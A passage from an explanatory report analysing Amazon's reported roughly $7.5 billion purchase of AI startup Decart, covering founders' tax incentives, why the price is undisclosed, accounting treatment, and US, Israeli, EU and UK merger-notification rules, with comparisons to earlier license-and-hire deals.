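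Founders usually have the opposite interest in their own tax. Israel's top rate is about 50% on salary and 35% on capital gains. If Amazon simply holds back part of what it owes the Decart founders for their shares, as Microsoft did, the founders keep $650 million of each $1 billion held back if the tax office treats it as payment for the shares, and $500 million if it treats it as pay. The investors lose nothing, because only the founders have to wait for their money.

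The founders gain, however, if Amazon offers less for the company and pays them the savings for staying. In a share purchase, moving $1 billion this way would reduce the founders' sale proceeds by their 64% share, which is $640 million, or $416 million after tax. They would receive the whole $1 billion as pay and keep $500 million after tax. They would therefore gain $84 million despite the higher tax rate on pay, while the investors would lose $300 million. In the asset purchase from the table, the founders would gain about $180 million from the same change, because money paid as salary also avoids the company tax.

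So the founders could gain from an arrangement that costs their investors much more. Startup investors usually have a contractual right to approve a sale, which limits founders' ability to make such an arrangement. Globes appears to have calculated its figures by multiplying the headline price by each group's stake. This gives founders and investors the same amount per share, but it isn't evidence that Amazon will pay them that way.

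Waiting also reduces what the money is worth. At a discount rate of 8% a year, $1.2 billion due in five years is worth about $820 million today, so the $1.6 billion package is worth about $1.2 billion, even if the founder is certain to receive it all. The founder might also leave early, or be dismissed by Amazon. Hexadite's agreement made exceptions for death, disability, dismissal and justified departure. Decart's founders presumably asked for similar protection, but no report describes any.

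Deferring payment means Amazon pays less if the founders leave, and it postpones much of the cost. But money can keep people in a job without making them work hard at it, especially people who may already have received hundreds of millions of dollars.

The founders' terms also don't require anyone else to stay. If the employees receive their $450 million soon after closing, engineers who know the software in detail could leave years before the founders do. Gilead reports that the Amazon and Anthropic offers differ significantly in the timing of payment and the conditions for employees. The value of the purchase therefore depends as much on how long Amazon's conditions would keep the engineers as on the founders' five years.

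## Why no public filing confirms the price

Amazon disclosed no terms when it announced the Decart deal, and the reporters who put the price at about $7.5 billion cited no official document. US securities law probably didn't require Amazon to publish the price of a deal this size, and US merger law bars the government from publishing the documents in which Amazon would have to state the price.

Amazon has also kept the prices of smaller deals private. It gave no price in August 2026 when it agreed to buy the Amsterdam company that created DuckDB, a database program, according to PPC Land's *DuckDB stays open source as AWS agrees to buy its Amsterdam creator*.

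### Securities filings and merger notifications

Companies listed on a US stock exchange file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) so that investors can judge what the shares are worth. The SEC puts these reports in a free online database, usually on the day it receives them.

Under the HSR Act, the US law on notifying large acquisitions, the buyer and the seller each send a merger notification to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, which use it to decide whether to object to the deal. Both companies attach the signed agreement and state the value of the deal, which also determines the filing fee. If Amazon has filed a notification for the Decart deal, US officials already know the price.

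The HSR Act exempts merger notifications from freedom of information requests and bars the antitrust agencies from making their contents public, except where they are relevant to a court case or an administrative proceeding. The agencies treat even the existence of a notification as confidential. Companies submit internal plans and market studies, and they would disclose less if their rivals might see them.

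An outsider therefore can't tell whether Amazon has notified the deal, is still preparing to, or has concluded that it doesn't need to. Anadolu Ajansı's paraphrase of Amazon's statement mentions regulatory approvals but doesn't name a regulator, so it doesn't answer the question. Some other authorities disclose their reviews. The European Commission, for example, lists the mergers it is reviewing in a public register, though the entries seldom include a price.

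### Was Amazon required to report the deal to investors?

A US company uses **Form 8-K** to report important events between its regular quarterly and annual reports, generally within four business days. Calcalist reported that the parties signed on the night of 22 November. Even if they signed on the 23rd, any 8-K the signing required was due by 30 November, allowing for the Thanksgiving holiday.

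Three items on the form could apply to a deal like this one.

| Form 8-K item | Event | Threshold | Decart at $7.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | Signing a material agreement outside the ordinary course of business | No percentage | About 0.9% of Amazon's total assets |
| 2.01 | Completing an acquisition | Price above 10% of the buyer's total assets or, for a business, above 20% on any of three size tests | About 0.9% of total assets and 0.3% of market value |
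| 3.02 | Agreeing to sell shares without registering them with the SEC | 1% of the buyer's shares | About 0.3%, even if Amazon pays only in shares |

The percentages use round numbers, but the deal is so far below the thresholds that the exact figures hardly matter. Amazon had a little over $800 billion in total assets at the end of 2025 and has probably grown since, which would make Decart's share smaller. Amazon's roughly 10.7 billion shares are worth about $2.7 trillion at $250 each, the price used for illustration earlier.

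Item 2.01 doesn't apply yet, because Amazon hasn't completed the deal. When it does, the $7.5 billion price would exceed 10% of Amazon's total assets only if those assets were less than $75 billion. The 20% tests apply if Amazon is buying a business. Securities law defines a business by whether its activity continues, and a purchase of assets can qualify. One test compares the price with the buyer's market value, and Amazon's shares would have to trade below about $3.50 for Decart to reach 20%. The others compare the two companies' assets and income. Decart has raised about $450 million in total, so it can't come close to 20% on either.

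Item 3.02 would matter if Amazon pays partly in shares, as Globes and Calcalist report. Shares given privately to a startup's owners are usually unregistered, which means Amazon doesn't publish a prospectus for them. The filing deadline runs from the signing of a binding agreement, even a conditional one. But at $250 a share, the whole $7.5 billion would be 30 million shares, below the threshold of about 107 million. The deal would reach that threshold only if Amazon's share price were around $70 or lower.

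Only item 1.01, which has no numerical threshold, requires real judgment. An agreement is **material** if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. On size alone, the Decart deal doesn't look material to Amazon. In February 2026, Amazon told investors it expected to spend about $200 billion that year on data centers and other capital projects, so $7.5 billion is roughly two weeks of that spending.

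Size isn't the only test, however. If Trainium is central to Amazon's future profits and Decart's software decides whether customers adopt it, an investor could reasonably want more information than a deal of this size would usually call for. Amazon announced the deal and its purpose in a press release but left out the price. It was probably entitled to do so, because most shareholders probably wouldn't value Amazon differently if the price were $7.5 billion rather than $6 billion. A company can also report an event voluntarily on Form 8-K, but few buyers use one to disclose a price they chose to keep out of a press release.

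### What changes when the seller is private

If Decart's shares traded on a US exchange, the purchase price would almost certainly be public. Shareholders would have to approve a sale of the company, and before the vote Decart would send them a proxy statement and file it with the SEC. A proxy statement gives the price and the form of payment. It usually also includes the financial advisers' estimates of the company's value and a history of the negotiations, with each bid and its date. That history would show whether Nvidia really outbid Anthropic in August.

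Decart is private, so nobody has to publish what its shareholders are told about a sale. The disclosure rules cover companies with shares listed on an exchange, and unlisted companies with more than $10 million in assets and either at least 2,000 shareholders or at least 500 who don't qualify as experienced or wealthy investors. Decart's owners are its founders, its employees and a group of venture funds, who are probably too few to reach those thresholds. They can approve a sale at a private meeting or by written consent.

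Amazon's shareholders don't vote on the deal either. Nasdaq, which lists Amazon, generally requires a vote when a buyer issues new shares equal to 20% or more of its existing ones, and Amazon would issue at most about 0.3%.

Private companies in the United States and Israel generally don't have to publish accounts. Bishop (2026), in *Why Amazon might pay billions for Decart, a 3-year-old AI startup*, noted Decart's undisclosed revenue in October. Without that number, outsiders can't do a common rough check on a reported price, which is to compare its ratio to sales with the ratios in similar deals.

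### Where a figure could still appear

Amazon's annual report for 2026, which it will probably publish in early February 2027, is the most likely place for the price to appear. Amazon has used its annual reports to disclose prices it first withheld. In 2018 it bought two private companies, the video doorbell maker Ring and the online pharmacy PillPack. In that year's report, Amazon listed their prices as $839 million and $753 million, after subtracting the cash the companies held. Each price was about half a percent of Amazon's total assets at the time. The Decart deal is nearly twice as large by that measure, so Amazon may well disclose its price too, though the figure might have to wait for a later report if the deal hasn't closed by then.

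Even then, Amazon may disclose few details. *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (Drecksler, 2026) describes a securities filing in which Amazon reported paying OpenAI $13.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and another $21.3 billion after the end of June. Those payments had depended on OpenAI listing its shares or reaching certain milestones. OpenAI had not listed, and Amazon didn't identify the milestones. Amazon could likewise report what it has paid for Decart without revealing the founders' targets.

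The OpenAI investment also makes the Decart payment harder to find in Amazon's accounts. Amazon's cash flow statement puts acquisitions and investments in private companies on the same line. With $50 billion going to OpenAI in 2026, a few billion dollars in cash for Decart wouldn't stand out, and any payment in shares wouldn't appear on that line.

Other filings could disclose those shares. Companies have to list unregistered share sales in their regular reports, even when the sales are too small for Form 8-K, and state the number of shares and what the company received for them. If Amazon reported issuing 12 million shares to Decart's owners when the price was $250, readers could infer a stock payment of $3 billion, but they still wouldn't know how much Amazon paid in cash. Amazon might also rely on a common exemption from registration that requires a short public notice, Form D, within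 15 days of the first sale. The notice must include the total dollar amount and whether the shares are part of an acquisition. But other exemptions require no notice, and any shares Amazon grants the founders through its employee stock plan would already be registered.

The US competition agencies might also publish a notice about the deal, but it would not give the price. Companies that notify the agencies of a deal normally have to wait 30 days before completing it, though they can ask for the wait to end early. If the agencies agree, they must publish a notice of early termination, which names the buyer, the seller and the business being sold. A notice naming Amazon and Decart would prove that the companies had notified the agencies and that the wait had ended early. The lack of a notice would prove little, because the companies may not have asked for early termination and the agencies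 can refuse it. If the agencies sued to block the deal, their complaint would probably state the price.

Israel's competition authority publishes its merger decisions, but these mostly record the buyer, the target and whether the authority approved the deal. A tax dispute would reveal more. The Tel Aviv court's 2025 ruling on Hexadite, a startup Microsoft bought in 2017, contains the price, the sums held back from each founder and the conditions for releasing them. Those details became public eight years after the sale, and only because Hexadite and the tax assessor disagreed.

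### Why Amazon's accounts may show a smaller number

If Amazon publishes a purchase price for Decart, the figure could be billions of dollars below $7.5 billion even if every press report is right, because accountants divide the money according to what it pays for.

| What Amazon pays for | How it records the payment | What readers may see |
|---|---|---|
| A business | Software and customer contracts as separate assets, and the rest as goodwill | A purchase price, if Amazon considers it material |
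| A group of assets | The cost divided among the assets, with no goodwill | Perhaps only an increase in intangible assets |
| Future work | An expense, over the years the person works | Part of a company-wide total for pay |

**Goodwill** is what a buyer pays beyond the value of the assets it can identify separately. If Amazon pays $4 billion for a business and values the software and contracts at $1.5 billion, it records $2.5 billion of goodwill. That includes the value of having a trained team in place, because under US accounting rules, a buyer can't list the team as a separate asset when it acquires a business. In a purchase of assets, Amazon would record the team as a separate asset and write off its cost over a few years.

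Even if Amazon signs a contract to buy only technology, accountants may find that it has acquired a business. If nearly all of the value lies in a single asset, the deal counts as a purchase of assets. Otherwise, accountants look for a working combination of resources and people that can produce something to sell. Decart has software, customers and a team that keeps improving the software, so Amazon will probably treat it as a business unless it decides that DOS accounts for almost all of the value.

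The founders' five-year terms have the larger effect. If a seller would forfeit a payment by leaving the job, US accounting rules treat that payment as wages for future work, even if the contract includes it in the price. Much of the founders' money would therefore count as wages if Globes describes their terms correctly.

In the earlier example, each founder would receive $400 million at closing and $1.2 billion for staying. The three founders together would receive $1.2 billion at closing and $3.6 billion for staying, while investors and employees would receive the other $2.7 billion without conditions. Amazon would report a purchase price of $3.9 billion and record the $3.6 billion as pay, at $720 million a year if it spreads the cost evenly. Amazon's stock-based pay is already roughly $20 billion a year, so outsiders could not identify the founders' share unless Amazon disclosed it.

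Earnouts would make the price even harder to determine. When an earnout doesn't require anyone to stay, the buyer of a business estimates the earnout's value on the day the deal closes and includes that estimate in the price. A 60% chance of having to pay $500 million would add about $300 million to the price, whether Amazon ended up paying the full amount or nothing.

### How strong the evidence is now

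All the evidence for the $7.5 billion price comes from anonymous accounts, and there are fewer of them than a reader might infer from the number of articles. Dina writes that one person gave Bloomberg its figure. Deutscher attributes the same Bloomberg story to "sources", so someone who read only Deutscher's article would think several people had confirmed the price.

The Financial Times can't have taken the figure from Bloomberg, because it already had it two days before the announcement, as Seyfferth (2026) reported in *Amazon steht laut FT vor Decart-Kauf für 6,8 Milliarden Euro*. In October, the Wall Street Journal cited more than one person on a deal that "could be valued at around $7 billion", according to KSL's *Amazon in talks to buy AI startup Decart for around $7 billion*. That was an estimate made during negotiations, and the later figure is only about 7% higher. But if the newsrooms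 relied on people on the selling side, those people gain prestige from a large number and have reason to count money that may never be paid.

Earlier deals suggest some caution about the reported price. News reports in 2018 put Ring's price at more than $1 billion and PillPack's at about $1 billion, but Amazon's accounts later listed $839 million and $753 million. Calcalist reported in 2017 that Microsoft was paying $100 million for Hexadite, but the court put the price of its shares at $75 million. The documented figures were between a sixth and a quarter lower than the reported ones. Amazon subtracted cash from its figures for Ring and PillPack, which explains part of the gap, and retention pay may explain some of the rest. Three deals are too few to support a forecast, but the same discount would put Decart's price at roughly $5.6 billion to $6.3 billion.

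The total price is probably $7 billion to $8 billion, counting every payment that depends on meeting targets or on staff staying. The evidence is much weaker for how much Amazon will pay at closing and how much it is paying for the technology alone. Dina describes the $7.5 billion as the price "for the assets". This is probably a loose description of the whole package, since Globes counts the founders' deferred money as part of that figure and Calcalist also included the deferred payments in its total. Taken literally, Dina's wording would leave out any extra pay for staying, and Amazon's full cost could be above $7.5 billion.

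## Whether merger law covers a purchase of technology and staff

Amazon can't complete its deal with Decart until regulators clear it. Dina reported this on the day of the announcement, and a week later Peddie wrote that the deal was still awaiting clearance. No report names the regulators. The US agencies and Israel's competition authority are the most likely to review it, because Decart has offices and staff in both countries, but EU and UK rules could also apply.

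Merger law in all four jurisdictions covers purchases of assets as well as shares, so neither Amazon's wording nor the form of an asset purchase exempts the deal. The form matters more for whether Amazon has to notify an authority and wait before completing the deal.

### What US law prohibits

Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. The HSR Act only requires companies to report large acquisitions and wait before closing them. The agencies can therefore challenge a deal that the companies didn't have to report, even after it has closed.

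When Congress passed the Clayton Act in 1914, section 7 covered only purchases of shares. A company could avoid it by buying a rival's factories instead, until Congress extended the section to assets in 1950. The section applies to purchases of any size. US courts have read "assets" broadly enough to include patents, trademarks and exclusive licenses, so section 7 would cover a purchase of the code and patents behind DOS.

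Hiring is harder to bring under section 7. If Amazon had only offered Decart's engineers better jobs, section 7 would almost certainly not apply. But if a buyer combines job offers with a license and a large payment to the old employer, the agencies can argue that the package amounts to acquiring a business. US courts haven't settled whether that argument is correct. The agencies could also use the laws against agreements that restrain trade and against unfair methods of competition, which don't require an acquisition.

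### When Amazon would have to notify the US agencies

The HSR Act applies to purchases of shares, assets and interests in partnerships and similar entities. According to DLA Piper's *FTC announces 2026 HSR thresholds*, companies have to notify a deal in 2026 only if the buyer would end up holding more than $133.9 million of these. If the buyer would hold $535.5 million or less, the companies must also meet size tests, which Saul Ewing's *Federal Trade Commission Announces 2026 Hart-Scott-Rodino Threshold Increases* (2026) gives as $267.8 million for one side and $26.8 million for the other. Above $535.5 million, the size of the companies doesn't matter.

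The reported price of $7.5 billion is 14 times the upper threshold. The HSR rules value unlisted shares at the agreed price, and assets at the agreed price or their fair market value, whichever is higher. If the price is too uncertain to calculate, perhaps because much of it depends on earnouts, the buyer has to estimate the fair market value.

Genuine pay for future work generally doesn't count toward the price, but excluding it would not bring this deal below the threshold. In the earlier example, $3.6 billion of the founders' money counted as wages, and the remaining $3.9 billion was still seven times the upper threshold. Excluding wages could reduce the filing fee, though. Lowenstein's *Federal Trade Commission Announces 2026 HSR Thresholds and Filing Fees* lists a fee of $2.46 million for deals worth $5.869 billion or more, and lower fees for smaller deals. Lowenstein also notes that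 the thresholds in force at closing apply, so they would be slightly higher if the deal closed after the next annual update, probably in February 2027.

### The waiting period and the second request

The 30-day wait starts once both companies have filed. When it ends, they can close the deal unless the agencies have issued a **second request**, a demand for many more documents and data (ITIF, *Comments to DOJ and FTC Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification*, 2026). In that case, they can't close until 30 days after both have substantially complied. Companies that close too early risk penalties of more than $50,000 a day.

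If Amazon and Decart had filed on 23 November, the day of the announcement, the first waiting period would have ended on 23 December. Merger agreements often allow the parties about ten business days to file, which would move that date to around 7 January 2027. The deal was still awaiting clearance on 30 November, but this reveals little because the waiting period would not have ended by then on either schedule. If the agencies issued a second request on 7 January and the companies took four months to comply, the deal could close on 6 June at the earliest. Companies often promise the agencies more time than the law provides.

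A buyer can also withdraw its notification and file again within two business days, usually without paying a second fee. This gives the agencies another 30 days to review the deal, which may avoid a second request.

Either the FTC or the Justice Department investigates a given deal, but not both. Here it would probably be the FTC, which reviewed Amazon's purchases of Whole Foods and the film studio MGM. In 2026 the Justice Department introduced a "targeted" second request, which lawyers at Paul Weiss consider friendly to business in Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option*. That option would help Amazon only if the Justice Department took the case. According to Law360's *FTC's Ferguson*, the FTC now challenges mergers only in federal court, and no longer also before its own administrative judges, so it would have to persuade a federal judge to block the Decart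 deal.

### The dispute over the notification form

The companies can also choose which HSR form to file because of a lawsuit. On 10 February 2025 the agencies introduced a longer form that required more documents and written explanations. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, had already sued in Texas. It argued that the FTC had exceeded its powers and had not justified the extra burden on companies, according to Katten's *FTC Reverts to Prior HSR Form After Fifth Circuit Denies Stay* (2026). A federal court struck down the new form on 12 February 2026, and in March the Fifth Circuit appeals court refused to keep it in force during the FTC's appeal.

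The FTC (2026) said in March that it was accepting the old form again and would still accept the longer one from companies that preferred it. Cernak (2026) reports that in May the agencies asked the Fifth Circuit to pause the appeal until 31 December while they considered revisions, and that they aimed to propose a new rule by the end of the year.

The return to the old form affects how much the agencies learn at the start, but not whether the Decart deal needs notification. On the old form, Amazon can explain less about how its own chip software overlaps with DOS. But Cleary Gottlieb's *The Old HSR Form is Back (For Now)* (2026) points out that the agencies can still ask for similar information during the first 30 days or through a second request.

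### Licenses and job offers under the HSR Act

For HSR purposes, FTC staff treat a license as a purchase of assets if it gives the buyer the exclusive right to make, use and sell something, excluding even the owner. A license would therefore count if it let only Amazon use, develop and sell DOS, and barred Decart from doing so. If Decart could still license DOS to Google, Amazon's license would be non-exclusive and would not normally count, whatever Amazon paid. A 2013 rule for drug patents also covers some licenses under which the owner keeps manufacturing rights, but there is no equivalent rule for software.

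A license back to Decart wouldn't change the result, because Amazon would still have bought DOS.

Hiring alone doesn't normally require a merger filing because an employment contract isn't a share, an asset or an interest in a partnership. A company could spend $2 billion on pay to recruit a rival's whole research team without filing, as long as it didn't also buy the rival's property.

The HSR rules let the agencies disregard any device that companies use to avoid notification, and apply the rules to the substance of the deal. If Amazon took a license that was non-exclusive on paper while Decart secretly promised never to license anyone else, the license would in substance be exclusive. The rule is harder to use when the license really is non-exclusive, because the agencies have to show that the companies meant to avoid notification, and companies can have ordinary commercial reasons for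 choosing a license.

The agencies think the current rules may be inadequate. In their March 2026 request for comments (FTC, 2026), they said that some deals may be structured to avoid notification and that they were considering changes to cover acquihires, "reverse acquihires" and certain non-exclusive licenses. In *FTC and DOJ Launch Joint Public Inquiry Into HSR Act Premerger Notification* (2026), the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher took the request as a sign that new rules may follow. Paul Weiss (2026) advised that if the agencies go ahead, clients will need to check whether their licenses and acquihires require a filing.

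Drafting such a rule would be difficult. Technology companies often sign non-exclusive licenses and hire from one another, and Davis Polk (2026) warned that a rule could require many filings for ordinary business that nobody has to notify today. A rule might cover only deals that combine a license with the hiring of most of a team, but the agencies would then have to define "team" and "most". CCIA (2026), a technology trade group whose members include Amazon, acknowledges a need for regulatory clarity on these deals, but wants the agencies to show why their existing tools are not enough before they add requirements.

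A new rule would probably come too late to affect the Decart deal, since the agencies took about 20 months to bring the 2025 form from proposal to use.

### The exemption for foreign companies and assets

The Decart deal may not need a US notification despite its price, because the HSR rules exempt some purchases abroad and Decart's sales may be low enough to qualify. The tests for exemption differ between purchases of shares and purchases of assets.

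If Amazon buys the shares of a foreign company, it doesn't have to notify US regulators of the deal unless the company has more than $133.9 million of assets in the United States or made more than that much in sales in or into the country in its last financial year. Cash and certain other investments don't count as US assets, so the money Decart raised in May would not by itself rule out the exemption. But a company counts as foreign only if it is organized outside the United States and has its principal offices abroad, and reports disagree on where Decart is based. Many Israeli startups with American investors also have a US parent company. If Decart does, the exemption doesn't cover its shares, however little it sells in the United States.

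If Amazon buys assets, their location matters instead. Assets outside the United States are exempt unless they produced more than $133.9 million of US sales in the seller's last financial year. A server in Tel Aviv is a foreign asset, but the location of software is harder to determine because engineers in two countries may have written it and customers anywhere can run it. Its legal owner, its patents and where the owner manages it could all be relevant.

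Suppose Amazon pays $5 billion for DOS and related assets, the foreign assets produced only $30 million of US sales, and 4% of the total value is in the United States, for example in US patents and customer contracts. The foreign part is exempt. The US part is worth $200 million, which is between the two thresholds, so the size of the companies matters. Amazon easily meets the larger test. Decart, as a software company, would need $26.8 million in total assets to meet the smaller one, and it raised $300 million in May. Amazon would have to notify the US agencies. If 2% of the value were in the United States, the US part would be worth $100 million and Amazon could complete the purchase without notifying them.

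Globes reports that Amazon is buying through Annapurna Labs. Under the HSR Act, whether a buyer is foreign depends on the company at the top of its group. That company is Amazon, so using Annapurna doesn't make this a foreign purchase by a foreign buyer.

### Three versions of the Decart deal

The US result depends on what Amazon is buying and on facts about Decart that neither company has disclosed. The table assumes that Amazon spends about $7.5 billion in each version. In the license version, Amazon pays $5 billion for a non-exclusive license to DOS and $2.5 billion to the people it hires.

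| Step | Share purchase | Asset purchase | Non-exclusive license with hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does section 7 apply? | Yes | Yes | Unsettled |
| Does the HSR Act treat it as an acquisition? | Yes, of shares | Yes, of assets | Normally no |
| Is it large enough? | Yes | Yes, before any foreign exemption | The price doesn't matter |
| What could exempt it? | Decart is a foreign company with few US assets and sales | Most of the value is abroad and US sales are low | It needs no exemption |
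| Undisclosed facts that matter | Decart's legal home, principal offices, US assets and US sales | Location and ownership of DOS, and its US sales | Actual license terms, side agreements and purpose |
| Likely result | Notification if Decart has a US parent, otherwise uncertain | Notification unless very little of the value is in the US | No notification unless the avoidance rule applies |

In the share purchase, the most important unknown is where Decart's parent company is incorporated. If a Delaware company owns the whole group, Amazon has to notify regulators of the deal, and the other unknowns no longer matter. If the parent is Israeli and its principal offices are in Tel Aviv, Amazon needs Decart's US sales and asset figures to determine whether it has to notify. Amazon would have these figures from due diligence, but Decart does not publish them. Moving the models into a separate company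 before the sale would not by itself exempt the purchase of the remaining company.

Amazon's public description fits the asset purchase best. If Decart's US operation owns DOS outright, the deal is almost certainly large enough that Amazon has to report it under the HSR Act. If an Israeli company owns DOS, whether Amazon has to report the deal could depend on the value assigned to the US part, which need not be proportional to the number of staff there. The 17 US employees Globes counted in August aren't assets under the Act, but the contracts, patents or other rights that a US company holds may be worth far more than its office equipment.

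A deal structured as a license would avoid notification most easily, but nothing in Amazon's announcement suggests that structure. The deal's dependence on regulatory clearance is further evidence against a license, although a foreign authority could require approval even if the United States did not require notification.

A US notification therefore seems likely but not certain. If the foreign exemption applies, the regulatory approvals that Amazon mentioned could all be in other countries. Some might not concern competition. Israeli law, for instance, requires companies that took certain government research grants to get approval before moving the resulting know-how abroad. There are no reports that Decart took such grants.

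### The tests in Israel, the EU and the UK

Outside the United States, most of the tests are based on how much the companies sell in a given country. This makes a large difference for Decart, which drew a very high price despite apparently low sales.

| Jurisdiction | Main tests | Could the Decart deal meet one? |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | Combined Israeli sales above about NIS 360 million, with at least two parties above a much lower minimum; or a combined market share above 50%; or one party is a monopolist | Plausibly |
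| EU | Combined worldwide sales above €5 billion, and EU sales above €250 million for each of two parties; an alternative test needs at least €100 million of EU sales from each of two parties | Almost certainly not |
| Germany | Price above €400 million, and the target has substantial operations in Germany | Only if Decart has significant business there |
| Austria | Price above €200 million, and the target is active in Austria to a significant extent | Only if Decart has significant business there |
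| UK | Target's UK sales above £100 million; or a combined share of supply of at least 25%; or one party has a 33% share and UK sales above £350 million, and the other has a link to the UK | Plausibly, under the last test |

Germany and Austria also apply sales tests to the companies, which Amazon's own sales would largely satisfy.

**Israel.** The Economic Competition Law treats buying a company's main assets, or more than a quarter of its shares or voting rights, as a merger. A share purchase of Decart would qualify. An asset purchase probably would too, since DOS seems to be most of what Amazon is paying for. It is less clear whether a non-exclusive license combined with hiring would qualify, because Decart would still own its main assets. But the law's definition doesn't cover only these cases, and the authority could argue that the license and hiring together have the same effect as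 a merger.

The combined sales threshold is about $110 million, at the exchange rate implied by Globes' estimate of the founders' tax. Amazon almost certainly exceeds that alone, since it runs cloud data centers in Israel and serves the Israeli government. But Decart must also meet a separate minimum, which is no more than about NIS 20 million ($6 million). Its sales in Israel may be below that if most of its customers are abroad, even though most of its staff work in Israel.

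The other Israeli tests don't depend on Decart's sales. If Amazon has more than half of any market in Israel, or significant market power in one, the law treats it as a monopolist that has to notify mergers, even if Decart doesn't operate in that market. The companies would also have to notify if their combined share of a market exceeded 50%, which could happen if the authority defined the market narrowly, for example as software for tuning AI models on Trainium. When a test applies, the companies can't complete the merger without the authority's consent. The authority has 30 days to decide and can extend that period by several months. It has no general power to call in mergers below the thresholds, though it can examine restrictive terms in the contract, such as a promise not to compete.

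**European Union.** EU merger law covers a lasting change of control over all or part of a business, whether through shares, assets or a contract. Assets count if they form a business with a market presence and sales that the European Commission can attribute to it. DOS appears to qualify because Decart markets it to customers as a platform that fits into their existing infrastructure, and the company's May funding announcement mentioned revenue from licensing it. The case would be weaker for code that Decart used only internally. A non-exclusive license alone wouldn't be enough, but a license together with most of a team can be. Both the Commission and the UK authority reached that conclusion in 2024 about Microsoft's deal with Inflection.

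Decart almost certainly falls short of the EU's sales thresholds. The lower test requires it to have at least €100 million of EU sales, and nothing in the reports suggests sales on that scale. The EU thresholds don't take the purchase price into account, which is why Germany and Austria added tests based on it. Those tests require a real local business, and Decart's known offices are in Israel and the United States. A few large cloud customers in Germany might be enough if their use of DOS gave Decart a significant position there.

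The Commission can also review a smaller deal if a member state refers it. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that a country can't refer a deal it has no power to review under its own law. Several countries, including Italy, Ireland, Sweden and Denmark, can review some deals below their normal thresholds. Italy used this power to refer Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, another Israeli company whose software makes better use of AI chips. A similar referral of the Decart deal is possible, but the country would have to show that the deal threatened competition in its territory, and Decart's business there may be very small.

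The Commission will probably learn of the deal anyway. Amazon is a "gatekeeper" under the Digital Markets Act, the EU law on the largest online platforms, and has to tell the Commission about planned acquisitions in the digital sector even if they fall below every merger threshold. It has to report the companies' sales and the deal's actual or estimated value. The Commission passes this information to the member states, which can then ask for a referral, and publishes an annual list of the acquisitions. Amazon doesn't have to wait for approval after reporting the deal, so the clearance that the deal needs can't come from this process.

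**United Kingdom.** The UK test is whether two "enterprises" cease to be distinct, and an enterprise can be just part of a business. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looks at what moves to the buyer, including staff, know-how, technology and customer contracts. A share purchase would satisfy this test, and a purchase of DOS with the people who develop it very probably would. A non-exclusive license combined with hiring most of the team might too.

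Decart is unlikely to have £100 million of UK sales. The 25% test requires both companies to supply or buy the same kind of product, so that the deal adds one company's share to the other's. The CMA has wide discretion in defining the product and could compare DOS with Amazon's own software for Trainium, but it would have to show a combined UK share of at least 25%.

The third test, which took effect in 2025, fits Amazon better because it doesn't require overlap with Decart. Amazon has UK sales of tens of billions of pounds a year, and it needs a 33% share of only one kind of product or service, which could be in online retail or cloud computing. Decart's side is much easier to meet, because a UK company, some activity in the country or sales to UK customers would be enough of a link. If Amazon is buying only DOS, the link has to belong to the DOS business, and UK sales of Lucy would count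 only if the deal included those models. Decart hasn't published a list of DOS customers by country, so outsiders can't tell whether the link exists.

UK notification is generally voluntary, so Amazon would not normally have to notify the CMA even if the deal met one of these tests. But the CMA can open an investigation into a deal that was not notified up to four months after it has closed and become public, and can order the buyer to keep the businesses separate while it investigates. Such an order would be awkward for a deal in which engineers start new jobs and begin changing the code immediately. A buyer that wants certainty can ask for clearance in advance, so Amazon could have made UK approval a closing condition even without a legal duty to notify.

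## How the deal compares with earlier technology-and-hiring deals

Between March 2024 and December 2025, large technology companies made several deals in which they paid a startup for its technology or shares and hired its leaders, while the startup stayed in business. Most were license-and-hire deals with a non-exclusive license, including two by Amazon. The Decart deal is similar in that the startup's leaders would join the buyer and part of the business would stay behind. But Amazon says it is buying Decart's technology, not licensing it, and it has to wait for regulatory clearance.

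The startups worked on different kinds of products. Inflection made a consumer chatbot called Pi, and Character.AI runs an app in which people talk to invented characters. Adept trained AI models to operate other software, Covariant builds models that control warehouse robots, and Windsurf makes a program that helps developers write code. Scale AI prepares data for training models, and Groq designs chips that run trained models quickly.

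The table also includes two deals of 2026 in which the buyer took the whole company.

| Deal | What the buyer got | Who moved | What remained | Reported price | Basis for the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Inflection, March 2024 | Non-exclusive license | Two of three founders, most staff | A company selling AI to businesses | About $650 million | Press reports |
| Amazon–Adept, June 2024 | Non-exclusive license | Five founders, about two-thirds of staff | A small company | About $330 million | Press reports |
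| Google–Character.AI, August 2024 | Non-exclusive license | Two founders, about 30 of 130 staff | The chat app | $2.7 billion | Press reports |
| Amazon–Covariant, August 2024 | Non-exclusive license | Three founders, about a quarter of staff | A robotics company with customers | About $400 million | Whistleblower complaint |
| Meta–Scale AI, June 2025 | 49% of the shares, without votes | Chief executive, a few staff | Nearly the whole business | $14.3 billion | Press reports; fits Scale's stated valuation |
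| Google–Windsurf, July 2025 | Non-exclusive license | Two founders, about 40 staff | The product and over 200 staff | $2.4 billion | Press reports |
| Nvidia–Groq, December 2025 | Non-exclusive license | Founder, president, about 90% of staff | A cloud service | $20 billion | A named investor |
| Amazon–DuckLabs, August 2026 | The company | The team | An open-source project | Not disclosed | None |
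| AMD–World Labs, September 2026 | The company | The team | No separate business | $8.2 billion | Reports of AMD's announcement |
| Amazon–Decart, November 2026 | The technology behind DOS | Three founders, researchers and engineers | The AI models, reportedly | About $7.5 billion | Unnamed sources |

None of the buyers in the six license deals gave a price when announcing the deal, so Decart's undisclosed price is normal for this group. The Groq figure has a better source than most because Alex Davis, whose firm Disruptive had led Groq's latest funding round, gave it to CNBC under his own name, though an investor has reasons to prefer a large number. Scale AI announced a valuation of more than $29 billion, and 49% of that is about $14.2 billion, which provides a rough check on the figure for that deal.

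License-and-hire deals have continued in 2026 on a smaller scale. In January, Google took a non-exclusive license from Hume AI, a startup that makes emotionally expressive voices, and hired its chief executive and about seven engineers.

### What a non-exclusive license gives the buyer

A non-exclusive license can cover nearly everything a startup has built. Amazon licensed Adept's models, datasets and other technology, according to *Amazon Onboards Adept*, a newsletter item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. But an internal Amazon memo, reprinted in Maginative's *Amazon Hires Adept AI Founders, Licenses Their Tech*, mentions only "a few datasets".

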